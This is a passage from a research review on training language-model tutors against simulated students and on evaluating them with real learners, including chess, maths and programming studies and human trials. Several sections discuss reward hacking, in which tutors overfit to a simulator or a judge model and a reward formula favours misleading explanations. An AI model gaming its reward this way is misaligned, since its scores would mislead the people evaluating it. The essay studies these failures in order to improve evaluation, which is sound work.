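One reward uses GPT-5.4 as the simulated student and depends only on the quality of the revised move. The other uses StudentSim and adds two scoring components, which the researchers call heads. The style head estimates how likely it is that the explanation is Socratic. The perception head estimates the probability of six kinds of false statement about the board, such as naming the wrong square or an illegal move. The StudentSim reward is

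$$r = \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{500}\right) \cdot e^{-2(1-p)} \cdot e^{-3b}$$

Here Δ is the improvement in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), limited to 1,500 in either direction. The tanh function keeps the first factor between −1 and 1. The variable *p* is the probability that the explanation is Socratic, and *b* is a weighted average of the six error probabilities. The GPT-5.4 reward is the first factor alone. Under both rewards, an illegal or missing move scores −1 for move quality.

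In one of the recorded games, Black advanced a pawn and turned an advantage of 425 centipawns into a disadvantage of 656. If the simulator finds the best move after the explanation, Δ is 1,081 and the first factor is 0.97. The table shows how made-up values of *p* and *b* would then change the reward.

| Explanation that leads to the best move | *p* | *b* | GPT-5.4 reward | StudentSim reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
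| Asks questions and describes the board correctly | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Names the move and describes the board correctly | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Asks questions but describes the board wrongly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.18 |

The GPT-5.4 reward does not favor any of these explanations. It does favor naming the move in general, because GPT-5.4 nearly always plays the move when the tutor names it but finds it only about half the time when the tutor asks Socratic questions. StudentSim has the same tendency to a lesser degree, and the style head counteracts it.

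When the simulator's move gets worse, the formula's first factor is negative, so the other two reduce the penalty. If the move is 250 centipawns worse, an accurate Socratic explanation earns −0.33, while one with *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5 earns −0.02. A tutor that misleads the student is therefore penalized less if it also describes the board wrongly.

Both tutors were trained with GRPO for 20 steps and wrote four explanations per position. If the batch size of 112 is the number of positions per step, as is usual in this software, each tutor wrote about 9,000 explanations during training.

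### What the chess players thought of the tutors

Eight competitive chess players then rated explanations by both trained tutors and the original tutor, without knowing which tutor wrote which. They marked severe factual errors and rated, from 1 to 5, the guidance and how well each explanation suited a student who prefers Socratic teaching. Each of the 74 annotations covers all three tutors.

| Reward | Explanations without a severe error (of 74) | Guidance | Personalization |
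|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56 (75.7%) | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53 (71.6%) | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim | 67 (90.5%) | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Players marked 18 explanations by the original tutor, which had no reinforcement learning, as seriously wrong. They marked 21 by the tutor trained with the GPT-5.4 reward and 7 by the tutor trained with the StudentSim reward. The differences were proportionally larger among the three strongest players, who gave 30 of the annotations. They marked 9 explanations by the original tutor as seriously wrong, 13 by the GPT-5.4 tutor and 2 by the StudentSim tutor.

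But the annotations cover only 30 positions. Three players rated each of 16 positions, which produced 48 of the annotations, so an error that all three found counted three times. The difference between 18 and 21 could therefore come from a single explanation. The drop to 7 is harder to attribute to chance, though the paper reports no margins of error and only one tutor for each reward.

The StudentSim tutor gave modestly better guidance than the original tutor. It scored 0.32 points higher overall, but only 0.14 points higher among the strongest players. These scores reflect opinions about the explanations, and no chess player used the explanations to improve a move.

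### Whether fidelity made the difference

As the researchers say, their comparison isolates the reward, because the tutors otherwise had the same starting point and training settings. But the two rewards differ in more than which model plays the student. Only the StudentSim reward has a style head and a perception head, and the StudentSim tutor improved most on the ratings that those heads target. The perception head penalizes false statements about the board, and the tutor made fewer serious errors. The players rated personalization for a student who likes Socratic explanations, so the researchers made the style head reward them too.

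They reply that the heads also depend on StudentSim, because each head takes as input StudentSim's internal representation of the tutor's explanation, and GPT-5.4's interface doesn't expose such representations. But the heads learned their judgments from other sources. The perception head learned from a program that checks chess rules and from labels by GPT-5.4, while the style head learned from a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The researchers could have applied these tools, or the trained heads, to the tutor's explanations and let GPT-5.4 propose the move.

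The personalization result also provides no evidence about the individual simulators, because the reward used the pooled one. The researchers chose the pooled simulator so that the tutor would improve for players in general. They did not test whether a tutor trained against one player's simulator would suit that player better.

A fairer test would cross the two factors:

| Who proposes the revised move | Without the heads | With both heads |
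|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Tested | Not tested |
| Pooled StudentSim | No result reported | Tested |

Results for the empty cells would show how much of the improvement comes from the heads. The paper mentions comparisons of reward variants when describing the computing resources it used, but it doesn't give their results.

Even the complete table wouldn't isolate the effect of fidelity, because StudentSim is also more responsive than GPT-5.4. The training loop doesn't directly use fidelity as the researchers measure it, because that measure concerns a player's unaided move, which the loop takes from the game record. The loop uses the simulator only for the move after guidance.

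To isolate the effect of fidelity, researchers could train two simulators on the same guidance examples but give one real players' unaided moves and the other a chess engine's. If the two were equally responsive, researchers could use each to reward a tutor, with the same heads and settings. The experiment seems feasible because adding guidance examples to StudentSim's training greatly increased its responsiveness but left its fidelity almost unchanged. If both tutors then helped real players equally, imitating players' unaided moves would not have improved the tutor.

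### Records of what programmers did after feedback

Programming courses can supply the evidence that StudentSim's chess and math records lack, because students often submit code, receive feedback and submit again. In *PARASTUDENT*, Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,911 submissions by 445 students in an introductory course at Berkeley. An AI tutor had commented on each submission that failed a test. The models predict a student's next submission from the student's earlier code and the tutor's comments.

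A judge model then decided whether each sentence of feedback had influenced the student's next edit and, if so, whether it had been applied correctly. The researchers assessed simulated edits in the same way, using problems that the models hadn't seen in training. They tested how well the simulated scores identified students who applied feedback more successfully than the median. The better ParaStudent model had an AUC of about 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for prompted models, where 0.5 is chance. The prompted models, including GPT-5, corrected the code too successfully, so their scores were of little use for predicting which real students would struggle.

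This is better evidence of realistic learning than StudentSim's responsiveness score, because it compares the simulator with what people did. It doesn't yet show that ParaStudent could reward a tutor, which requires the harder comparison between different feedback to the same student. The students in this comparison differed in their code and problems as well as their feedback, so the model may partly be using the earlier code to identify who is struggling. On new problems, giving the better model the feedback reduced its average error in predicting the share of tests passed only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.27. All the data come from one course. *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* likewise trains models on students' debugging histories and reports a benefit from including feedback from the programming environment.

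In *KASER*, Duan, Fernandez and Lan (2026) focus on students' errors. Ordinary fine-tuning often produced a simulator that wrote correct code whatever the student's level. They therefore continued its training with GRPO, rewarding similarity to the student's code, agreement with the student's errors, and variety among the attempts. To score errors, they divide the number of errors the real and simulated programs share by the number of distinct errors across the two. If each program has two errors and they share one, the score is 1/3.

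On two collections of student programs, KASER's average score for predicting an individual student's errors was only 0.16 and 0.18, though higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers combined all students' errors on a problem, the overlap was 0.75 and 0.82. KASER can therefore predict fairly well which errors a class will make, but rarely which student will make them. That may be enough to train a tutor to handle a realistic range of mistakes. But KASER uses only each student's first submission, so its data don't show whether feedback would correct those mistakes.

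## Checking whether the tutor has fitted itself to its simulator

No matter how researchers build a simulated student, a tutor may raise its training score in ways that work only on that student or only with the judge used in training. When much of the improvement comes from these methods, the tutor has overfitted to its simulator.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes one such trick in conversational models generally. Some simulated users agree with whatever the model in training outputs, including its errors, so the model can earn reward by getting their approval instead of completing the task.

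### Where a false gain can come from

One way a tutor can fit itself to its simulator is by exploiting a quirk of a single student model. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B made fewer arithmetic slips when its earlier messages were in numbered steps. A tutor that kept asking for numbered steps would then score well in EDUARDO's masked test without explaining anything. A gain that shrinks when a different model plays the student is a sign of this problem.

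Testing the tutor with a different simulator won't show whether it relies on a habit that most language models share. Several of the models that Do and colleagues tested dropped an assigned mistake after almost any objection, and chat models often restate what they have just read. A tutor that relied on these habits could do well with every simulator and still do badly with children. It would be a warning sign if the simulated students' gains persisted when researchers replaced the tutor's hints with irrelevant ones. Otherwise, researchers would have to test the tutor with real learners to find the problem.

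The third source is a weakness of the judge. It shows when another judge gives the same dialogues lower marks, or when marks rise with something that has little to do with teaching, such as length. In *PEARL*, reinforcement learning raised the average mark from 81.5 to 88.6 but stretched the dialogues from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. The researchers later added a penalty for extra turns, which cut the length from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. The average mark did not fall, but the mark for Socratic guidance dropped from 93.3 to 88.6 and the mark for adapting to the student from 93.9 to 90.7. The judge may have been rewarding length alone on those two criteria.

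### Changing the student

A cross-simulator test looks for the first kind of false gain:

1. Train the tutor with student A.
2. Have the trained tutor and the base tutor (the same model before training) teach students A, B and C, with the same problems, turn limits and judge.
3. For each student, subtract the base tutor's score from the trained tutor's.
4. Compare the gain with A to the gains with B and C.

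The subtraction matters because some simulated students produce high scores for every tutor. A trained tutor can therefore score higher with B than with A without having improved more with B.

*PEARL* tests whether its tutor has fitted itself to its simulator by using simulated students from two earlier projects, MathDial and SocraticLM. Its own simulated student is a Qwen model with a record of what the student has mastered and a profile of five traits, such as perseverance and attention. Before each reply, this simulator chooses an intention, such as asking for help, and then writes a message to match.

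| Student in the test | Base tutor | Trained tutor | Gain | Share of the gain with its own student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own simulator | 79.6 | 92.9 | 13.3 | 100% |
| MathDial's | 82.3 | 93.3 | 11.0 | 83% |
| SocraticLM's | 78.6 | 93.5 | 14.9 | 112% |

The tutor kept most of its gain with one unfamiliar student and gained even more with the other, so there is little sign that it depends on a quirk of its own simulator.

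But each of these scores is the average of a judge model's eight marks for teaching, and the student never takes a test. The result shows that the judge rates the tutor's dialogues about as highly when the tutor works with other students, but it doesn't show that those students learn more.

This kind of improvement should also carry over easily. Two of the eight marks account for 64 to 73% of the gain, depending on the student. One is for not giving away the answer, and the other is for metacognition, which includes asking students to explain or check their reasoning and summing up the method at the end. A tutor can do all of this with any student, however the student responds.

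A study of general chat assistants suggests what such a test can miss. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, with judge models setting the reward. The simplest user was a language model told to play a person who wants something. Others opened with a real person's message or had a random persona, such as an impatient one. The researchers also fine-tuned two users on messages people had sent to chatbots. The table shows how much two of the trained assistants gained over the untrained one, on a 100-point scale.

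| User in the test | Gain after training with the simple role-playing user | Gain after training with the first fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| Simple role-playing user | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Role-playing user with a real opening message | 19.6 | 24.2 |
| Role-playing user with a persona | 16.7 | 21.7 |
| First fine-tuned user | 12.0 | 21.6 |
| Second fine-tuned user, from later conversations | 11.9 | 21.7 |

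The assistant trained with the simple user kept 84 to 98% of its gain with the other role-playing users, but only 60% with the fine-tuned ones. Suh and colleagues then had 283 people compare pairs of assistants on writing tasks. The assistant trained with the simple user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained one, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1%.

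So an assistant can gain 12 points with an unfamiliar simulator without people rating it any better. If the researchers had tested it only with other role-playing users, they would have noticed little wrong. MathDial's and SocraticLM's students are also role-playing models, so *PEARL*'s test might miss the same problem. The comparison is limited because writing a blog post with an assistant is very different from learning mathematics. On a separate benchmark, using the simple user or the fine-tuned one made no significant difference to how well the assistants handled maths and coding requests.

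*MIMESIS* (2026) tests transfer more widely, again with general agents. Agents trained with its simulator, which had learned from human conversations, outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulator when tested with each of nine user models not used in training. The researchers conclude that a simulator needs to be evaluated separately on how closely it resembles people and on how well agents trained with it perform with other simulators.

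### Changing the judge

The scores for *PEARL*'s own simulator came from the judge used in training, so the cross-simulator test apparently changed the student but not the judge. *PEARL* also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the tutors' dialogues.

| Tutor | Training judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Base tutor | 79.6 | 69.1 |
| Trained tutor | 92.9 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.9 | 90.4 |

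The trained tutor outscores the base tutor by 13.3 points with the training judge and 15.1 with Gemini, but its narrow lead over GPT-5.1 doesn't persist when Gemini is the judge. Teachers who compared dialogues without knowing which tutor was which also preferred GPT-5.1, choosing it in 52% of cases and the trained tutor in 38%. The training judge's scores probably overstated the tutor's performance slightly relative to models that hadn't been trained on them.

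Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't a fully independent check either. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model in the same family, labeled the 803,000 examples that the training judge learned from. If both Gemini models favor the same superficial features, the trained tutor would score well with either judge. Adak and colleagues raise the more general concern that a model used to check a tutor can share biases with the reward model or the simulator.

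### EDUARDO outside its training environment

Macina and colleagues also tested their tutors on conversations from outside the training environment. They took 500 recorded dialogues each from MathDial and Eedi, had the tutor write one mid-dialogue reply in place of the human teacher, and used Ped-RM to compare the two replies. The table shows how often the tutor's reply won.

| Tutor size (parameters) | MathDial, before training | After | Eedi, before training | After |
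|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30% | 78% | 39% | 72% |
| 9 billion | 38% | 82% | 57% | 78% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 71% | 66% | 67% |
| 27 billion | 82% | 89% | 84% | 82% |

The two smallest tutors improved a lot, but they started from an unusually low level. Before training, many of their messages in the training environment were empty. If they also sent empty messages here, part of the improvement is that they now reply. The 14-billion-parameter tutor, which sent empty messages less often, hardly improved.

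The largest tutor gained seven percentage points on MathDial, more than chance would usually produce with 500 dialogues. On Eedi it lost two points, which could easily be chance. Only the Eedi conversations involve real students, so it is a little discouraging that the tutor didn't improve there, though it was already beating the human teachers 84% of the time.

How much the tutor improved also depends on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of the largest tutor's teaching, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose only from 3.67 to 3.74 on MathDial and from 3.27 to 3.31 on Eedi. *PEARL* compared reward models with teachers' preferences on 300 pairs of dialogues and found that Ped-RM, MathTutorBench's model, agreed with the teachers only 50.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for *PEARL*'s own model. The comparison isn't quite fair to Ped-RM, which rates single replies and not whole dialogues, but it is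 a reason not to rely on Ped-RM's win rates alone.

Unlike these tests, the TutorMoments benchmark includes a student that answers the tutor's replies. The student is played by Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had no part in EDUARDO's training. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 conversations per tutor from 0 to 1 on scaffolding, rigor and avoiding too much help. Each tutor ran with two prompts, a plain one and one that stated the scoring criteria.

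| Tutor and prompt | Scaffolding | Rigor | Avoiding too much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B before training, plain | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| 27B after training, plain | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 27B before training, with criteria | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 27B after training, with criteria | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with criteria | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

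With the plain prompt, training improved all three scores considerably. This is the best evidence that EDUARDO's tutor learned habits that aren't specific to Llama 3.1 8B, since the student and the judge both differ from those in training.

However, a better prompt achieves much of the same effect. The untrained model with the criteria in its prompt beat the trained model with the plain prompt on rigor and on avoiding too much help. When both had the criteria, training added only 0.05 to 0.08. Training still has some practical value, because the trained tutor behaves better without the criteria in its prompt and does far less reasoning before each reply. But if a paragraph of instructions can produce a teaching move, seeing that move in the trained tutor is weak evidence that it discovered how to help a student learn.

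A more direct check would be to repeat EDUARDO's masked test with another small model as the student and see whether the trained tutor raises that student's score on new problems more than the base tutor does. Macina and colleagues report learning gains only for Llama 3.1 8B, the student their tutors trained with.

### The re-test of TutorRL-7B

Macina and colleagues also tested the released TutorRL-7B in their environment. It gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for Qwen2.5-7B, the model it started from. In the original evaluation, the tutor trained with λ = 0.75 gave away the solution in only about 10% of dialogues.

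Most of the jump probably comes from a change in measurement rather than from overfitting. The untrained Qwen model, which had never trained with any simulator or judge, leaked in 29% of dialogues in the original evaluation and 93% in the re-test, so the measurement must have changed a great deal. The student was Llama 3.1 8B both times, but the setups differ in several ways.

| | Original evaluation | Re-test |
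|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Tutor's instructions | The ones it trained with | EDUARDO's |
| First message | From the student or the tutor, at random | From the student |
| Turn limit | 16 | 22 |
| Problems | 500 from BigMath | 494 from BigMath, after further selection |

The definition of leakage may matter most. EDUARDO's training judge also rejects hints that name the key method too early, while TutorRL's had no rule against them. If each paper's evaluation judge followed rules similar to its training judge's, many dialogues that passed TutorRL's evaluation would fail EDUARDO's. Longer dialogues also give the tutor more chances to leak.

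Comparing odds suggests how much of the training effect remained in the re-test. Before training, the tutor leaked answers in 29.3% of dialogues, which gives odds of 29.3 to 70.7, or 0.41. Training with λ = 0.75 reduced the odds to 0.12, a factor of 3.5. In the re-test, the odds were 13.1 for the base model and 4.8 for TutorRL-7B, a factor of 2.7. If the released model is similar to the λ = 0.75 tutor, training still made it noticeably less likely to give answers away, but this is hard to see because nearly every dialogue fails the stricter test.

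When the student was tested on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden, it gained 0.13 with TutorRL-7B as its tutor and 0.14 with the base model. Whatever TutorRL-7B learned about raising scores on the tutored problem didn't carry over to this test.

### Why simulated gain is a poor way to rank tutors

Ranking tutors on the student's gain alone to avoid the trouble with judges works badly in EDUARDO's environment, because the gains are so close together.

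| Tutor | Gain on the new problem | Dialogues with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.14 | 93% |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.13 | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 0.19 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.21 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.24 | 7% |
| EDUARDO, 4 billion parameters | 0.25 | 31% |
| EDUARDO, 27 billion parameters | 0.29 | 9% |

Macina and colleagues note that every competent tutor produces a gain between 0.19 and 0.29, while tutors that mostly hand over the answer still produce 0.13 or 0.14. They conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, so differences in teaching have little effect on it. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model gives the solution away in nearly every dialogue, but its gain is only 0.02 below Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

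Each gain also has a margin of error of about 0.04 with 494 problems. The margin for the difference between two tutors is √2 times as large, or nearly 0.06, if the errors are independent. Researchers would need about 1,800 problems to detect a difference of 0.03. They would need fewer if they compared the tutors problem by problem, since all the tutors teach the same problems, but small differences in rank in the table still mean very little.

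A masked test on the *tutored* problem separates the untrained tutors much better. The student gains about 0.2 with the two that usually tell the answer and over 0.4 with the Gemini models. But the test becomes a poor way to compare tutors once they have trained on it. In EDUARDO's ablation, the tutor rewarded for that test reached 0.40 while leaking the answer in 47% of dialogues.

### Mixing students, separating judges and stopping early

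Macina and colleagues recommend training against a varied set of students but leave this to future work. The advantage formula shows why it might help. Suppose half the dialogues in a group use a trick, half teach honestly, and the two kinds earn different rewards. The half with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other half gets −1, however large the difference. If training rotates among three students and the trick earns more than honest teaching with only one of them, it gets +1 in a third of the groups and −1 in the rest, so training discourages it. If the trick earns more with two of the three, training encourages it.

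All dialogues in a group have to use the same student, as they do in *PEARL*. Otherwise, a dialogue could earn a high advantage just because it had the easiest student. Even with rotation, the tutor might learn to recognize a student by its writing and use a trick only on the students it works on.

The students would have to differ in more than their profiles. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trains customer-service agents, uses four kinds of user profile, but a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes all the users' messages in training. *PEARL* similarly gives one Qwen model many combinations of knowledge and traits. Varying the profiles can keep a tutor from specializing in one kind of learner, but all the simulated students still share any quirks of the underlying model.

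Suh and colleagues provide some evidence that varying the simulated user's persona helps, but much less than fine-tuning the user on human data. They tested the assistants with the second fine-tuned user. The assistant trained against the simple role-playing user scored 73.0, the one trained against users with random personas scored 76.8, and the one trained against the first fine-tuned user scored 82.8. Using a larger and newer model as the role-playing user brought no significant improvement. In *StudentSim*'s chess experiment, too, using GPT-5.4 as the student produced a worse tutor than using the small trained simulator, although the two rewards also differed in other ways.

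A mixed group should also include uncooperative students, since tutors often give the answer to students who press for it, as Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) found in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*.

Separate judges for training and testing are easier to arrange, but they only reveal overfitting after it has happened. Basing the reward on more than one judge makes overfitting less likely. Suh and colleagues averaged scores from a Qwen model and a Mistral model during training, then used three models from other developers for their benchmark. Averaging reduces the reward for exploiting one judge's bias, but it doesn't help against a bias that both judges share.

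Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier version of the tutor, when performance outside training stops improving. The training reward can't show when to stop, because it may keep rising as the tutor overfits. Researchers have to test saved versions of the tutor with a student that isn't used in training. If the gain with the training student, A, rises from 0.22 to 0.29 while the gain with the held-out student, B, peaks at step 50 and then falls, they should keep the version from step 50. They then need a third student for the final evaluation, because they have already used B to choose the tutor.

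EDUARDO's training saves a version of the tutor every 25 steps, so a typical run of 100 steps would produce four. Macina and colleagues report results for only one version of each tutor, so it isn't clear whether a tutor trained for fewer steps would have worked better with other students.

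## Testing the trained tutor with people

A tutor that does well with an unfamiliar simulated student may still not help people learn. Only a trial with people can show whether it does. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a trial for a tutor whose training reward came from a simulated student's problem solving. A search of arXiv preprints posted since June 2025 found none, but it would have missed a trial that a company reported only on its own website.

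The survey by Adak and colleagues, which covers work up to August 31, 2026, grades each study by the strongest claim about learners that its evidence supports. It credits TutorRL and the tutors by Scarlatos and colleagues and by Nam and colleagues with evidence about how a task or conversation turned out, but not with measured human learning. Only one of the 88 studies met the survey's criterion for transfer or delayed retention.

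EDUARDO and *StudentSim* appeared after the survey's cutoff. Macina and colleagues call transfer to human learners "a separate question" and address it with benchmarks, judge models and another simulated student. The chess players in *StudentSim* only gave their opinions of the tutors' explanations.

The closest thing to such a trial is *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested an algorithm in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. The algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem by simulating how a student's mastery would develop under different sequences of problems. But the simulated learner was a simple mathematical model calibrated on real students in a pilot study, and the algorithm didn't train the chatbot, which was the same for everyone. On a final exam taken without AI,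 students given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than students given a fixed one.

### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM on the maths platform Eedi in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The platform offered help whenever a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong. It randomly assigned 91 pupils to written hints about their mistake and 74 to chats with a tutor. For each chat, it chose at random whether a human tutor would write the messages alone or LearnLM would draft them. A human tutor checked every draft and could edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

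| Result after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one correct answer in the rest of the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

On the second try at the same question, human tutoring and LearnLM both beat hints by more than 25 percentage points. On the next topic, human tutoring led hints by only 4.5 points and LearnLM by 10. Some of this drop is expected because the questions cover a different topic. Still, these results from real pupils show how much a test on the tutored problem, like TutorRL's, can overstate what pupils will be able to do later.

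LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors is promising but uncertain. Under the researchers' model, there is a 95% chance that the true difference lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval).

The supervisors also deserve some of the credit. They sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. In 44.3% of these edits, they changed the pace of the conversation to avoid exasperating the pupil. One tutor described pupils who had the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM kept asking them to explain it. Training with a simulated student that can't leave would do little to teach an AI tutor when to stop.

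The researchers describe LearnLM as a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash fine-tuned for teaching dialogue, not as a tutor rewarded for a simulated student's answers, so the trial is not evidence for simulator rewards. Its measurement, in which real pupils answered a question on a new topic without help, is still worth copying. Choosing the tutor separately for each chat is not worth copying, because the same pupil could get LearnLM one day and a human the next. The trial therefore can't show what several weeks with either would do.

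### StudentBench

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study that included a group without tutoring. The participants were 2,383 paid adults, mostly aged 18 to 24, who took practice tests for the GRE, a graduate school admission exam, in summer 2026. Each person took a 27-question test in maths or verbal reasoning and reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes. Each was randomly assigned to spend the next hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos. They then took a second test with new questions. The researchers varied which version came first, so that a difference in difficulty wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

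The group without tutoring improved by 7.8 percentage points. Human tutoring added another 7.0 points and AI tutoring another 6.2, so more than half of the AI-tutored students' improvement would probably have happened without tutoring. No group practised GRE problems without a tutor, so the study can't separate the benefit of the AI tutors' conversation from that of the practice problems they set.

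Northcutt and colleagues tested whether AI and human tutoring work equally well by setting equivalence bounds of 0.25 standard deviations, or 4.09 percentage points, in either direction. They would call the two equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fell inside these bounds. Finding no significant difference would not have been enough, since a small study often misses a real one. AI tutoring met the criterion, coming out 0.58 points behind human tutoring, with an interval from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 ahead.

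These bounds are quite wide. Human tutoring was worth only 7.0 points, so an AI tutor with less than half that benefit could fall within them. The actual interval is more convincing because it makes losing more than about a third of the benefit unlikely. The human comparison is the weak point, with only 140 sessions, many with the same few tutors. The result held when the researchers left out people who had taken both the maths and the verbal test. But it did not hold for verbal reasoning alone, and it held for neither subject in a simpler check that grouped sessions by human tutor.

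After assignment, the researchers also excluded 186 AI sessions in which students had hardly participated. Such exclusions can make a tutor that bores students look better than it is. They removed between 3% and 15% of otherwise eligible sessions, depending on the tutor. Restoring 184 of these sessions changed the difference between AI and human tutoring from −0.58 to −0.43 points, so the exclusions had little effect here.

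*StudentBench* also shows why expert ratings can't replace a learning test. Its 51 expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and their preferences clearly separated most of the AI tutors. But students' average learning gains with the 12 AI tutors tested in both subjects ranged only from 12.1 to 16.0 points, and the researchers detected no significant difference among the tutors (*p* = .755). Anthropic's Opus models did particularly well in the expert comparisons, but their students' gains ranged from the highest of the 12 to the third lowest. The experts may well be right about which plans are better, but an hour with a better plan didn't measurably increase learning.

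All the AI tutors were general-purpose models with prompts for planning and teaching. None was trained for this study in a loop like EDUARDO's, so their success isn't evidence that simulator rewards work either.

### A trial of the training method

To test the method itself, researchers could take one base model and randomly assign each learner to one of three tutors:

- The base model without further training.
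- The same model trained on simulated learning gain, with EDUARDO's rules against giving away the solution and making false statements.
- The same model trained on a rubric consisting of those rules alone, without the simulated student's test score.

All three need the same carefully written prompt, because a good prompt alone produced much of the improvement in EDUARDO's tutor. Ideally, researchers would also train several tutors on each reward, in separate runs, so that one lucky run couldn't decide the result.

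The important comparison is between the two trained tutors. If both beat the base model by the same amount, the improvement probably came from the judge's rules, and the simulated student was an unnecessary expense. If the tutor trained on simulated gain does better, training with the simulated student made it better at teaching people. In TutorRL, adding the student's score to the judges' verdicts nearly tripled the simulated gain, but nobody knows how much of that improvement would carry over to people.

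Each learner should keep the same tutor throughout and take three tests without it, each with new problems: one before the lessons, one right after them and one about a month later. A tutor whose learners score highest on the immediate test but not on the later one has improved performance without improving retention. Testing the tutor on a frozen student can't detect this difference.

Researchers also have to count the people who leave the trial. Suppose everyone stays with tutor A and gains an average of 10 points. With tutor B, 30% of learners get tired of the questions and leave after gaining 3 points, while the rest gain 12. B is ahead by 2 points among those who finish, but its average among everyone assigned to it is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 3 = 9.3 points, so A is better. Researchers therefore have to invite the people who left to take the tests too. In the Taipei study, 1,047 students enrolled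 and the main analysis covered 770. The reasons for exclusion included dropping out and cheating, though Chung and colleagues found no significant difference in attrition between the groups.

### How many learners it would take

The number of learners needed in each group, or arm, depends on δ, the difference in average scores that the trial should detect, measured in standard deviations:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

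The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which carries a 5% risk of finding a difference when the tutors are equally good. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For δ = 0.2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392, or about 390 learners per arm.

| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | Learners per arm | Learners in three arms |
|---|---|---|
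| 0.10 | 1,570 | 4,700 |
| 0.15 | 700 | 2,100 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 1,180 |
| 0.30 | 175 | 520 |

A difference of 0.2 between two tutors may be optimistic. In *StudentBench*, the benefit of AI tutoring over no tutoring was about 0.38 standard deviations of the gain, and 0.2 is more than half of that. Longer courses might produce larger differences, but the five-month Taipei course had an effect of 0.15.

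If pre-test and post-test scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the pre-test cuts the required number of learners by about half, from 390 per arm to about 200. However, if a fifth of the learners miss the delayed test, the trial has to enroll 490 per arm to end up with 390. Testing all three pairs of tutors with a strict correction for multiple comparisons raises the required number from 390 to about 520 per arm. Randomly assigning whole classes would require many more learners, since classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar results.

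If the trial finds no difference, it should report whether the confidence interval lies within bounds set in advance, as *StudentBench* did. Showing that two equally good tutors are equivalent within 0.2 standard deviations takes about 430 learners per arm, slightly more than detecting a difference of that size.

### Comparing simulated and human rankings

A cheaper test asks whether simulated gain puts tutors in the right order. Researchers measure several tutors' gains with the simulated student, measure the same tutors' gains with people, and compare the two rankings. This made-up example has five tutors:

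| Tutor | Rank by simulated gain | Rank by human gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on simulated gain | 1 | 3 |
| Trained on the rules alone | 2 | 1 |
| Base model | 3 | 2 |
| Gives the answer at once | 4 | 4 |
| Only says "try again" | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Here it is 0.7, but with five tutors, chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 12% of the time. The simulator also gets the most important comparison wrong, because it ranks the tutor trained on it first, while people learn more from both the base model and the tutor trained on the rules. Learning less from the trained tutor than from the base model would suggest that the tutor had learned to exploit the simulator.

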